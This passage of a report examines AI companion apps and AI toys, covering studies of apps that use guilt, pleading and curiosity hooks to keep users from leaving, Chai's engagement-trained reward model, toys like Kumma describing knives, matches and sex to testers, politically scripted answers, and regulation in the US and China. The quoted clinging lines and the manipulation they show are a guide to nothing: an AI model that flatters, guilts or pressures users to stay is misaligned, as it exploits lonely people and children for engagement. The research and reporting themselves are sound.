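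The remedies the states want include penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. An order against "sycophancy" would be hard to enforce without an agreed test, and the court would have to decide how much agreement with a user is too much. OpenAI's own launch process had no such limit in April 2025.

### OpenAI's defence and its protections for teenagers

OpenAI replied to the eight states that no system is perfect and that ChatGPT has age-specific protections many other AI products lack. It has added most of these since the Raines sued. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off its memory. Parents can also get an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their accounts and behaviour, so that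 a teenager who entered a false date of birth might still get the teen version. The company has also supported California's new law on companion chatbots.

ChatGPT for Teens combines the age estimate with the under-18 principles. The comparison with other products is fair up to a point, since Grok's website did not ask testers for an age. But the states are suing partly over how easily users can get around some of ChatGPT's safeguards, and having more protections than other products does not address that complaint.

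An age estimate also affects only which rules apply. The teen version still depends on a model whose behavior comes from training, and the GPT-4o update showed that this behavior can change in a day without any change to the rules. A useful test would be to send each new version the same messages from a lonely 15-year-old, before launch and again after months of remembered conversations, and count how often it suggests talking to another person. OpenAI could publish that count beside the principle the model is meant to follow.

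## Companion apps that try to keep users from leaving

OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o more pleasing during a conversation. Companies that sell companionship also have a financial interest in how a conversation ends, because they earn more from subscriptions, paid extras or advertising when users stay. Researchers can look for signs of that interest by saying goodbye to a companion and recording its answer.

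For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp said goodbye to companion apps 1,200 times. They first checked whether people say goodbye to software at all. In three collections of real chats, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell such as "gtg" or "ttyl", and the share could exceed half in long conversations. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) quotes De Freitas, who teaches at Harvard Business School, as saying that a goodbye gives the company a "voluntary signal that you're about to leave the app". A business that earns money from engagement is tempted to use that signal.

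### How six apps answered a goodbye

The researchers tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and a wellness app called Flourish. They used GPT-4o to play the user, which sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" after four exchanges of small talk. They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes per app, each from a new account or a fresh conversation. Two researchers independently checked every reply for six tactics, which ranged from suggesting the user was leaving too soon to refusing permission to go.

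PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, while Flourish never used any. The reported overall figure of 37.4% is the average without Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31.2%.

Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time. De Freitas and colleagues take its result as support for their assumption that an app's purpose affects how it behaves, but one app is thin evidence. The researchers picked popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and users probably wrote many of them, so the rates for those apps partly reflect what users like to write. Replika is a fairer comparison because, like Flourish, it offers a single supportive companion, and it still tried to keep the user from leaving in nearly a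 third of its replies.

### How long people stayed, and what it cost the company

To test whether clinging messages keep users chatting, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. The software then prompted participants to choose and send a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a plain farewell or one of five lines taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once by pressing a prominent button or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

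In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one goodbye and the reply to it, then rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table combines the results.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Wish to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at something worth staying for: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
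| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer: "You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Suggests it is too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

The apps also ignored the goodbye in 3.2% of the manipulative replies, a tactic the experiments did not test. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.

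All five lines kept people longer than the plain farewell. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more messages is large because it compares 3.6 messages with almost none, and the extra time was under a minute and a half. Participants were saying goodbye because the software had told them to, so they may have been less keen to leave than someone who needed to be somewhere.

The hint kept people chatting by making them curious. The other lines worked partly by making people angry, which led them to write back and object. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effect. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to one of the five lines. Three-quarters of those people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One person whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

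Another experiment, with 1,160 adults, tested the hint after conversations of 5 and 15 minutes. It worked equally well after both, so a companion can delay someone's departure without having a long relationship with them.

Messages in which the companion grabbed the user's arm or claimed to need them sharply increased people's wish to quit. They also made people more inclined to criticise the app to others and to think the company deserved to be sued. The teasing hint kept people longest but did not measurably increase any of these risks to the company. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that companies should reconsider these tactics, or "consider maybe only using some of them rather than others". A company acting on these results would drop the arm-grabbing and keep the hint, which is close to the "You'll never believe…" phrasing that OpenAI later reduced in ChatGPT.

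### Companions that cling for months

The end of a relationship with an AI companion is harder to study than the end of a single chat. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were dating or had dated an AI companion, nearly all aged 18 to 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats.

Several companions acted as though they needed care. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, and would not believe her when she swore she did. When a man told his companion on ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises De Freitas's explanation that such lines draw users in because companions seem to need care as well as give it, so users start to feel responsible for them.

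One woman's companion on an app called BIMOBIMO would block her when they argued, and she had to win him back. The arguments used up her free daily messages, and she then had to pay for more. Her account shows that the app could earn money from quarrels, but not that anyone designed them to do so.

A companion on Character.AI told a woman what to wear, insulted her and threatened suicide when she tried to leave him. This case is the most frightening, but it is weaker evidence of a commercial aim. Another user had based the companion on a book character with a mental illness, so the cruelty may have come from the book or the character definition. Even so, the company's model wrote the threat, and its filters let it through.

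Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions "are designed to hold onto" their users. They describe "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and tend relationships. Their interviews and chat excerpts document the behaviour well, but they had no company records to show that it was designed. Six participants had used general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok, some of which are not sold as romantic partners. Researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, also included general assistants in a classification of 37 manipulative patterns, according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots*.

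### Relationship levels, points and paid features

Features around the chat are better evidence of a company's choices than the chat itself, because someone has to build them. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi as they were in November 2025. From a list of more than 130 apps, the researchers chose the five with the most users among those that simulate relationships and let users customise a character. One researcher followed a script on a factory-reset phone, signing up, exploring the free version, buying virtual currency and a subscription, and then cancelling. At least two researchers marked up the recordings of each app.

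They counted 276 "dark patterns", which they define as interfaces that steer or misinform users, intentionally or not, in ways that benefit the designer at the user's expense. Of these, 87 involved missing, unclear or misleading information, and 100 involved skewed choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". The other 89 fitted neither group. The totals ranged from 50 in Nomi to 63 in Replika. That difference is too small to rank the apps confidently, because the markers sometimes disagreed about whether something was a dark pattern or ordinary marketing.

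Linky, Paradot and Replika each give the user's relationship with a character a level, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy". Paradot also awards relationship points, similar to Grok's affection score. It once raised the level suddenly without explaining why. Linky, Paradot and Replika all give users virtual currency for opening the app each day, and Linky puts that reward on the page that sells subscriptions. Linky and Paradot also give users virtual currency for turning on notifications.

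Some features use the character to sell, so a user who declines is turning down something that looks like a friend. Paradot announced that the companion was forming memories, then asked for an upgrade when the user tapped to see them. Replika shows the companion in the background of its subscription page, and the companion expresses pleasure when the user buys it something.

The researchers also told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. The Nomi companion replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". The Replika and Linky companions asked why. The HiWaifu companion tried mild guilt before the character walked away, and Paradot produced a picture of the character with a blank expression. One reply per app can't establish how often this happens, but Nomi's answer shows that an app without levels or a shop can still produce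 a plea to stay.

### From income to a line of dialogue

A company's need for income could affect what its companion chatbot says. The company chooses how to charge, sets a target for how much people use the product, and trains or designs the chatbot to meet that target. The chatbot then says something that keeps the user from leaving. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

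| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Income to usage target | Chai's developers describe user retention as the measure that companies often try to improve | Documented at Chai, inferred elsewhere |
| Usage target to choice of replies | Chai selected replies with a model trained on whether users kept chatting | Documented for 2023 |
| Choice of replies to a clinging goodbye | The method would reward one, but no published record shows it doing so | Inferred |
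| Income to levels, currency and paywalls | Rauh and colleagues recorded the features in use | Features documented, motives inferred |

How a company charges may affect what it wants from users. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, cite an investment firm's estimate that companion apps earn about $0.03 per hour of use, mainly from subscriptions, and could earn five times as much with advertising. For someone who chats for an hour a day, that is roughly $11 a year without advertising and $55 with it. Subscribers pay the same however long they chat, and each extra hour adds to the company's computing costs. The company therefore mostly needs them to renew, which gives it a reason to make the companion hard to give up. Advertising revenue grows with each hour of use, so it gives the company a reason to prolong each chat.

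Chai's reward model scored replies by whether users kept writing, so a gracious farewell would usually score poorly because it is usually the last message in a chat. Under a stricter setting, Irvine and colleagues also marked down the few replies before the last one, so friendly talk leading up to a goodbye could lower the chatbot's score too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training records contain 1,000 goodbyes answered with "Bye, take care" and 1,000 answered with "Wait, one more thing". If 50 users wrote again after the polite reply and 600 after the teaser, the reward model would learn to score the polite reply at about 0.05 and the teaser at about 0.60. When a user later said goodbye and the chatbot drafted both replies, the app would show the teaser.

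Knowing that a company trains its app for longer chats is not enough to predict how the app will handle a goodbye. Of the five apps in the audit that tried to keep users from leaving, Chai did so least often, although its developers had published the clearest account of training for longer chats. The company may have changed its method since 2023, and the researchers tested Chai through an API instead of the app itself.

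### Imitation or design?

"You're leaving already?" is an ordinary thing for a host to say at the door. The novels and chat logs used to train a model will contain many such lines, along with lovers begging each other to stay. De Freitas and colleagues did not measure how often people say such things to each other, so their audit can't show how much of the clinging exceeds normal human talk. They also leave open whether the clinging comes from the operator's instructions, from training towards a target or from an unplanned effect of tuning, and whether the designers know about it.

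The most direct evidence of why a chatbot clings to users would be a system prompt with instructions for answering goodbyes. Without such a prompt, researchers could send the same farewells to a model before and after its training on engagement. If the share of clinging replies rose from 10% to 40%, the training would have caused the increase, even if the phrases originally came from fiction. Researchers could also run the same character definition on several companies' models. Clinging on every model would suggest that the character's author was responsible, while clinging by every character on one app would suggest that the company was.

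A company's own test records could show what it knew. If staff compared two versions, saw that one kept people chatting after they had said goodbye, and released it for that reason, then the company chose that behavior, no matter who first wrote the words. Anyone enforcing legal limits on engagement features, such as those in California's Adam's Law, would want the same records. Imitation is also a weaker excuse once a company has learned of the problem, because Flourish's results suggest that a companion can simply say goodbye.

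### Do these products exploit loneliness?

Muldoon and Parke argue that the business model is the problem. People turn to a companion because they are lonely, but its maker gains when they come to depend on the companion, so the company can profit from prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve. Muldoon and Parke call this the "engagement–wellbeing paradox". Their paper's title adapts "cruel optimism", the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's term for an attachment to something that promises a better life but stands in the way of it.

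Muldoon and Parke argue that constant affirmation makes the companion important to how users manage their feelings. The user is then exposed, because the company can change the companion's personality or add new charges whenever it likes, and only the user can be hurt. They also argue that time with an undemanding companion replaces the practice that human relationships require. They reproduce advertisements for Replika and say that the company behind it has explicitly targeted lonely men and people who experienced childhood trauma.

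One objection is that users report real comfort and can leave. Muldoon and Parke accept that companions may relieve loneliness and that the harmful pattern does not affect everyone. De Freitas, according to the HBS AI Institute, thinks reliable support from a companion can be beneficial. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt less alone on a trip because her companion pretended to know a nearby restaurant, and another thought $40 was well spent on a companion that seemed to understand his autism. Six of the 16 participants had ended their relationships with their companions. In the farewell experiments, even the most effective line held people for less than two minutes on average.

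But being able to leave doesn't make it easy. One participant wanted to give up the app Kindroid but went back because its characters looked so alive. Another had second thoughts about deleting Replika after her companion's emotional farewell. The comfort users get also does little to justify pressuring them to stay, since enjoyment did not explain why people in the experiments stayed. The exploitation argument is therefore more convincing against particular practices, such as making users feel guilty for saying goodbye or staging a quarrel that leads to a paywall, than against selling companionship at all. Proving the broader claim would take evidence that users become lonelier over time and that the company gains from it.

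### Most of the people studied were adults

Participants in the farewell experiments had an average age between 42 and 46. Chen and Hiniker's participants were all 18 or over, and Muldoon and Parke limit their argument to adults. The audit used a language model to play the user.

The audit and the app evaluation still matter for children because they record what the software did, and a 14-year-old who enters an adult's date of birth may get the same goodbye and the same relationship levels. Neither study shows what an account registered to a teenager would get.

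The experimental results are harder to apply to children, who could react more strongly or less strongly than adults. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a webinar summary, De Freitas (2026) adds that curiosity was less likely to keep people in the conversation if they sensed an intention to manipulate them. A ten-year-old may be slower to suspect that a friendly character has a motive. But many adults stayed out of politeness, and a teenager who feels no duty to be polite to software might just close the app. Rauh and colleagues reasonably consider children and teenagers particularly vulnerable because their idea of relationships is still developing, but they did not test this.

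Researchers could fill part of this gap without involving children, by repeating the 1,200 goodbyes from accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17. That would show whether companies let younger users leave more easily. Ethically measuring how a lonely 13-year-old responds to "I exist solely for you" would be much harder, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the effects on adolescents to future research.

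## AI toys and China's rules for companion AI

A teenager usually has to enter a false date of birth to reach a companion meant for adults, but a four-year-old can use a talking bear without one because the maker designed it for that age. The maker seldom trains the language model behind the bear's speech, though. Most makers of popular AI toys say or suggest that they use a leading AI company's model, according to NBC News' December 2025 investigation *AI kids' toys talk about sex*. China alone had more than 1,500 registered AI toy companies at the time.

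### How a toy gets its words

When a child speaks to the toy, software turns the speech into text. The toy maker's server adds a system prompt and sends both to the model, which usually runs on another company's computers. The maker may filter the reply before a speech program reads it aloud in the toy's voice. The toy maker is therefore an operator and chooses the toy's name, manner and rules.

A toy maker might instruct its model, "You are a cuddly bear talking to a four-year-old. If the child asks about fire or knives, say that this is a question for a grown-up." Without the second sentence, the model may answer much as it would answer an adult. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) quotes a $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs as saying, "Lighting a match is simple, but it's important to do it safely". That answer would suit an adult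 with a candle. The most likely explanation is that the maker's instructions or filters did too little to adapt an adult's chatbot to a small child.

Makers also get simpler things wrong. FoloToy, a Singapore company, sold a talking sunflower that kept telling NBC's reporters it was a cactus, a teddy bear or both. Its chief executive, Larry Wang, said the company had released the toy before fully configuring it. The sunflower was probably running on instructions for FoloToy's other characters.

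### Kumma, the bear that ran on GPT-4o

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reported on four AI toys tested by the US Public Interest Research Group Education Fund (PIRG), a consumer group. They were Kumma, a FoloToy teddy bear built on OpenAI's GPT-4o; Grok, a stuffed rocket with no connection to xAI; and two robots, Miko 3 and Robot MINI. Companies marketed these toys for children between 3 and 12, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider.

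Kumma did worst. It told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags in a home (Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*) and discussed sexual practices in detail. AFP reports that the testers raised the subject at one point, that Kumma then asked about the user's own preferences, and that some of these conversations lasted up to an hour. Few small children would start such a conversation, but PIRG's summary, reproduced by FlowingData (2025), describes a toy "introducing new ideas we had not brought up".

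Two of the four toys also sometimes discouraged testers from leaving, much as companion apps do with adults. R.J. Cross, who led the research, told NBC News that the toys' safeguards "can become more porous over time". Common Sense Media later found that the safeguards on xAI's Good Rudi also weakened in long conversations.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within a day of the report, telling PIRG that the developer had violated its policies (Landymore, in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*). FoloToy stopped selling all its toys and announced a safety audit. Within weeks Kumma was on sale again, and PIRG found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual practices, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

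It is less clear which model the new bear used. FoloToy said on its website that the bear ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, AFP reported. Wang then told NBC News that FoloToy was running partly on OpenAI's GPT-5, while OpenAI said FoloToy was still banned. Unlike some OpenAI models, GPT-5 can't be downloaded and run without the company's permission. If Wang was right, FoloToy probably reached GPT-5 through a reseller or another customer's account, and OpenAI could not see every product that used its model.

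The suspension worked quickly, but only after outsiders had bought the bear and talked to it for hours. It also meant a bear with the same name and face could run on a different model a few weeks later. A parent who had read a review of the first version would have had no obvious way to tell that the model had changed.

### Age rules that stop at the chatbot

OpenAI's terms exclude children under 13 from ChatGPT, and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, sets the same limit for its chatbot. Anthropic limits its own Claude apps to adults but lets other companies offer versions to children with added safeguards. A three-year-old too young for ChatGPT could still talk to the AI toy Kumma, which used an OpenAI model.

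The rule that OpenAI cited to NBC News prohibits operators from using its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old". This covers what Kumma said but does not forbid selling a chatbot to toddlers. OpenAI evidently has no objection to toys in principle, since it had a partnership with Mattel, which had not yet released an AI toy. It makes sense to treat a toy differently from an open chat window, because its maker can confine it to stories and animals. But this arrangement leaves the toy maker to do most of the work of protecting a young child, and the maker may be a small company with no expertise in child development or language models. OpenAI's later principles for teenagers do not solve this problem for a four-year-old.

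Cross pointed to the same weakness. PIRG had found toys that used OpenAI's models but broke OpenAI's policies, and she thought some toy companies did not fully understand how they were using the models.

Two of the seven toys PIRG tested for its 2026 report, the GoLabs panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects, according to Daily Voice. The filters on both became less reliable as conversations went on. The bunny had also failed PIRG's test in December 2025, when Alilo, its Chinese maker, called safety for children "non-negotiable" and promised a rigorous review.

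Shops can withdraw AI toys from sale when suppliers do not. The toynews-online.biz blog post *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's moved to withdraw two of the tested toys. In early December, consumer advocates urged US states to ban AI toys for children, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026).

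### What the parent who buys the toy can find out

Disclosing which AI model a toy uses would be a first step, because parents could then look up the developer's rules and any independent tests of the model. In December 2025, even NBC's reporters struggled to get this information.

| Toy | What the maker said about the model | What OpenAI said |
|---|---|---|
| FoloToy's toys | Partly GPT-5, according to the chief executive | FoloToy is banned |
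| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | "ChatGPT", on the packaging and in the manual | Alilo is not a customer |
| Curio's Grok | Refused to name it; website and privacy policy refer to OpenAI | Curio is not a customer |
| Miriat's Miiloo | Did not reply to NBC News | No statement reported |

The companies may be using OpenAI's downloadable models, getting access through someone else, or misdescribing their products. A buyer cannot tell which, and even a buyer who knew the correct model name would not know the toy maker's system prompt or filters.

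Asking the toy does not help either. Miko 3 told PIRG's testers, "Your thoughts and feelings are safe with me," and promised to tell nobody else. But its maker's privacy policy allows the company to collect children's conversations, share their data with other businesses, and keep data about a user's face, voice and emotional state for up to three years. Presumably, the model had learned to talk like a friend who keeps secrets and had no reliable information about the policy. PIRG also found that none of the toys in its December report let parents limit how long a child used them without paying extra or going to a separate service.

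The best check most parents can make is to talk to the toy themselves for much longer than a few minutes and ask it the questions they hope their child will never ask.

### Miiloo's answers on Taiwan and Xi Jinping

Miiloo is a plush toy with a high-pitched child's voice, made by the Chinese company Miriat for children of three and over. It was among the top inexpensive results when Americans searched Amazon for an AI toy. NBC reporters asked it why Chinese President Xi Jinping looks like Winnie the Pooh, a comparison that Chinese censors suppress. Miiloo called the question "extremely inappropriate and disrespectful". When they asked whether Taiwan is a country, it repeatedly lowered its voice and gave some version of "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. That is an established fact". Taiwan governs itself and rejects that claim.

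Miiloo also gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match and sharpening a knife. Someone in the supply chain had set stronger safeguards against jokes about Xi than against questions about knives.

NBC News wrote that the toy seemed to have been programmed to reflect the Chinese Communist Party's values. This goes a little further than the evidence, because Miriat may not have programmed those values into it. NBC did not name the toy's AI model. A later press account said it was DeepSeek's, but neither Miriat nor DeepSeek has confirmed this, so the identification remains weak.

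Miriat could have inherited the answers from the model its toy was built on. Since 2023, China has required generative AI services for the public to "adhere to the core socialist values", as translated in Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* translates a draft national standard for training data. The standard treats censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety, alongside protection from physical harm. A developer that trains a model this way passes the result on to every toy built on it, including toys sold abroad.

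A toy maker can also choose such answers itself. China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, obtained test records for another toy, an AI version of the cartoon cat Talking Tom. Its makers asked it hundreds of questions. Most were innocent, such as how to spell "elephant", but testers also told several versions of the toy that Xi was autocratic. One replied, "Your statement is completely wrong," listed Xi's achievements and suggested talking about something happier. The testers adjusted the model where they thought it necessary, although the underlying model had probably already passed the state's safety review.

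The records also show that conversations with the toy were filtered. When a tester mentioned Taiwanese separatists, the model wrote an answer that the toy never spoke. A question about the Tiananmen incident got no response. So a child in China may hear an answer the model learned in training or one the toy maker adjusted, or may hear nothing because of a blocked keyword.

Miiloo more likely inherited these answers from its underlying model than got them from Miriat's prompt. The 2023 rules apply to services offered to the public in China, so a company selling to American families has little legal reason to write such answers. The contrast with the knife question also suggests inheritance, because the model's developer would have dealt with politics but left child safety to the toy maker, which should have handled it. But Miriat may have exported a product it had prepared for Chinese customers.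 Researchers could investigate by asking the model the same questions without Miriat's prompt. If it gave the same answers, Miriat probably inherited them.

Even if the toy's answers came from the underlying model, Miriat would still be responsible for them. It could have chosen another model, or instructed this one to say that people disagree about Taiwan and that a parent could explain. The scolding tone is a separate problem from the politics. A three-year-old would notice that the toy sounded cross about a question, even without understanding the reference to Xi.

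### Common Sense Media's tests of attachment

A reporter can catch answers about knives and Taiwan by asking one question and quoting the reply, but a toy that encourages a child to become attached is harder to catch because each sentence may sound kind. In January, Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) examined this by testing Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, three popular AI companion toys, with accounts for children aged 6 to 13. The testers judged 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children and rated the overall risk "unacceptable".

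The assessment concludes that the toys are designed to create emotional attachment, and that some makers tie this attachment to subscriptions. A parent who stops paying may then have to explain to a child why a friend has changed or gone quiet. All five toys NBC tested encouraged play more mildly, by repeatedly asking follow-up questions or otherwise urging the user to continue. Miko 3 also gives a child "gems" for turning it on or completing a task. The child can exchange them for virtual stickers, and they work much like the daily rewards in companion apps.

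Magical thinking is normal in children aged five and under, according to CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026). A child playing with an ordinary teddy bear invents both sides of the conversation and can make the bear tired, wrong or sorry. With an AI bear, a company shapes the replies, which can include asking the child to stay.

Common Sense Media advises that no child of five or under should use AI toys and that parents should be cautious for ages 6 to 12. The tests used accounts for children of six and over, so the advice against use by younger children is based more on what is known about early childhood than on the test results. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a non-profit that campaigns to limit children's exposure to technology, says no major study has shown how AI affects very young children.

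Nearly half of parents in a Common Sense Media poll had bought an AI toy or considered it. Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* reports that most did not want the toy to act as a friend, though almost one in five did. A maker that sells every buyer a toy designed to be a devoted best friend is therefore giving most of them something they don't want.

### What China's Measures cover

China has gone further than most countries in regulating relationships between people and companion AI. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July. In summer 2025, Chinese media had reported that an AI chat app encouraged a ten-year-old girl to harm herself, and regulators had summoned the company.

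The Measures apply to services that offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a full Japanese translation. The draft, Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), did not require the emotional interaction to be continuing. The final version also exempts customer service, work assistants, education and similar services if they do not involve continuing emotional interaction.

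A talking toy can fall within this definition. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the law firm Han Kun, gives children's companion toys as a typical example of emotional AI in physical form. A toy bear that comforts a child every night should not be exempt just because it is also called "educational".

### Emotional dependence and the right to leave

The Measures prohibit providers from excessively pandering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, or damaging users' real relationships. Providers also may not make replacing social contact or controlling users' psychology a design goal. Under this second rule, a regulator could use a company's internal targets as evidence even if no single reply looked harmful.

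The invented system prompt that told a chatbot to make a 12-year-old feel that nobody else understood her would almost certainly break these rules. The prompt meant only to keep her talking is harder to judge. The ban on pandering lists flattery, dependence and damaged relationships in one clause. It is unclear whether a regulator must prove all three, and it would be difficult to prove that a chatbot damaged a friendship.

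Providers must also tell users that they are dealing with AI, remind them again if they show signs of dependence, and prompt them to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user asks to leave by voice or keyword, or closes the window, the provider must stop promptly and may not prolong the interaction. The teasing "before you go" messages that kept American adults chatting longest in the farewell experiments would probably be illegal in China.

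The Measures also require the service to respond with calming words when a user shows extreme distress and to encourage them to seek help. If the provider detects a clear danger to life, it must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact, whose details it must collect at registration. This could save a child's life, but it also requires companies to watch intimate conversations closely enough to detect the danger.

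### Children and their guardians

Providers may not offer minors virtual relatives, virtual partners or other virtual intimate relationships. This ban is broader than New Mexico's order against romantic and sexualised conversations, because it would also rule out a character like Meta's Big sis Billie for a 15-year-old. It does not mention friends, so a company could arguably still sell a minor a devoted virtual best friend, though a regulator might treat that as an intimate relationship.

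For other human-like companions, children under 14 need a guardian's consent. Providers must try to identify minors and switch them to a special mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of use, block particular characters and limit spending. They have no right to read a character's instructions, so they can block it without knowing what its author told it to do.

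The Measures forbid content that could lead minors to copy unsafe behaviour or form bad habits, which seems to cover a toy bear that explains how to light matches. They also require providers to get separate consent before training a model on conversations, including children's, that contain sensitive personal information. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction* warned that a consent requirement in the draft would make user data almost impossible to obtain, and the final text limits the requirement to sensitive information. The rule still gives Chinese families some control over whether a child's confidences are used to train later models.

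### The political requirement survived

The draft required training data to be consistent with "socialist core values" and to reflect traditional Chinese culture. The final Measures no longer mention traditional culture but still require the data to be consistent with those values. Providers must also ensure their services do not generate content that violates them.

The party's official list has twelve of these values, including freedom, equality, patriotism and friendliness. The political purpose is clearer in the rest of the clause, which bans content that harms the nation's honour, incites subversion of state power, promotes illegal religious activities or spreads "historical nihilism", the party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. The clause also prohibits pornography, gambling and incitement to crime, so a provider has to build protections for children and for the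 government into the same system.

The 2023 rules already imposed this requirement on AI in China, so removing it from the Measures would have exempted few companions. Its removal would still have signalled that the state saw a child's companion as a special case. A companion must not make a lonely child dependent on it, and it also must not give that child a frank answer about Tiananmen. Only the first duty protects the child, and the second applies equally to adults.

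Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the Measures apply only to the public within China and probably do not cover foreign providers. A Chinese toy sold in Ohio can therefore give its model's political answers without the time reminders, guardian controls or ban on pressing users to stay when they say goodbye that a child in Shanghai should get.

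### Who must comply, and what happens if they do not

Kumma's history shows why the rules need to distinguish between suppliers. Two legal scholars at Xiamen University, 董 and 汪 (2026), criticise the Measures for not doing so in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. The draft loosely defined "provider", but the final text has no definition and does not distinguish a company that deals with users from one that only supplies the model. Both could therefore face the same duties, or each could blame the other.

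The scholars would give most of the responsibility to the company that deals with users, because it designs the product and profits from their attachment. A model supplier's responsibility would grow with what it knew and could control. It would have to prohibit manipulative uses in its contracts, look for risky patterns and cut off customers if necessary. OpenAI cut off FoloToy, but only after PIRG had identified the risks. The scholars also object that the Measures base protections for vulnerable users on age alone and overlook adults with mental illness or intellectual disabilities.

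Providers must submit a safety assessment to the provincial regulator before launching a service, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. The assessment covers training data, users' ages and the protection of minors. App stores must check that a companion app has completed it. The Measures don't require anyone to show the assessment to parents.

Where no other law sets a penalty, a serious violation of the Measures carries a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or up to twice that if it harms someone's life or health. These fines are small for a large company, but regulators can also order it to stop offering the service. The Measures have been in force for less than five months, too short a time to judge how consistently officials will use that power or whether they will enforce the rules on emotional dependence as firmly as those on political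 speech.

### What Western governments ask of models

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares China's draft rules with laws in New York and California. According to the paper, the American laws treat AI as a value-neutral tool, let users decide what relationship they want with it, and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. China's approach assumes that users are vulnerable and builds values into the design.

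This contrast is useful but too simple, because a law that makes a chatbot direct a suicidal teenager to help also puts a value into the product, as does a court order against romance with minors. 段 and colleagues point to two European examples, the EU's rule that companies must tell people when they are dealing with AI and Italy's €5 million fine against Replika over data protection. These rules concern safety, honesty and privacy, and they don't stop a companion from criticising the government that made them.

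The closest American counterpart to China's political requirement is probably *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a harmful ideology. The US government is therefore also trying to influence what models say by deciding which ideology counts as bias. The order could affect models sold to the public too, since a developer might find it cheaper to train one model for federal agencies and everyone else. But it applies only to what the government buys, so a toy maker can ignore it and still sell a bear to the public. A company in China that ignores the core values can lose the right to offer its service.

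## What children and teenagers learn about friendship from chatbots

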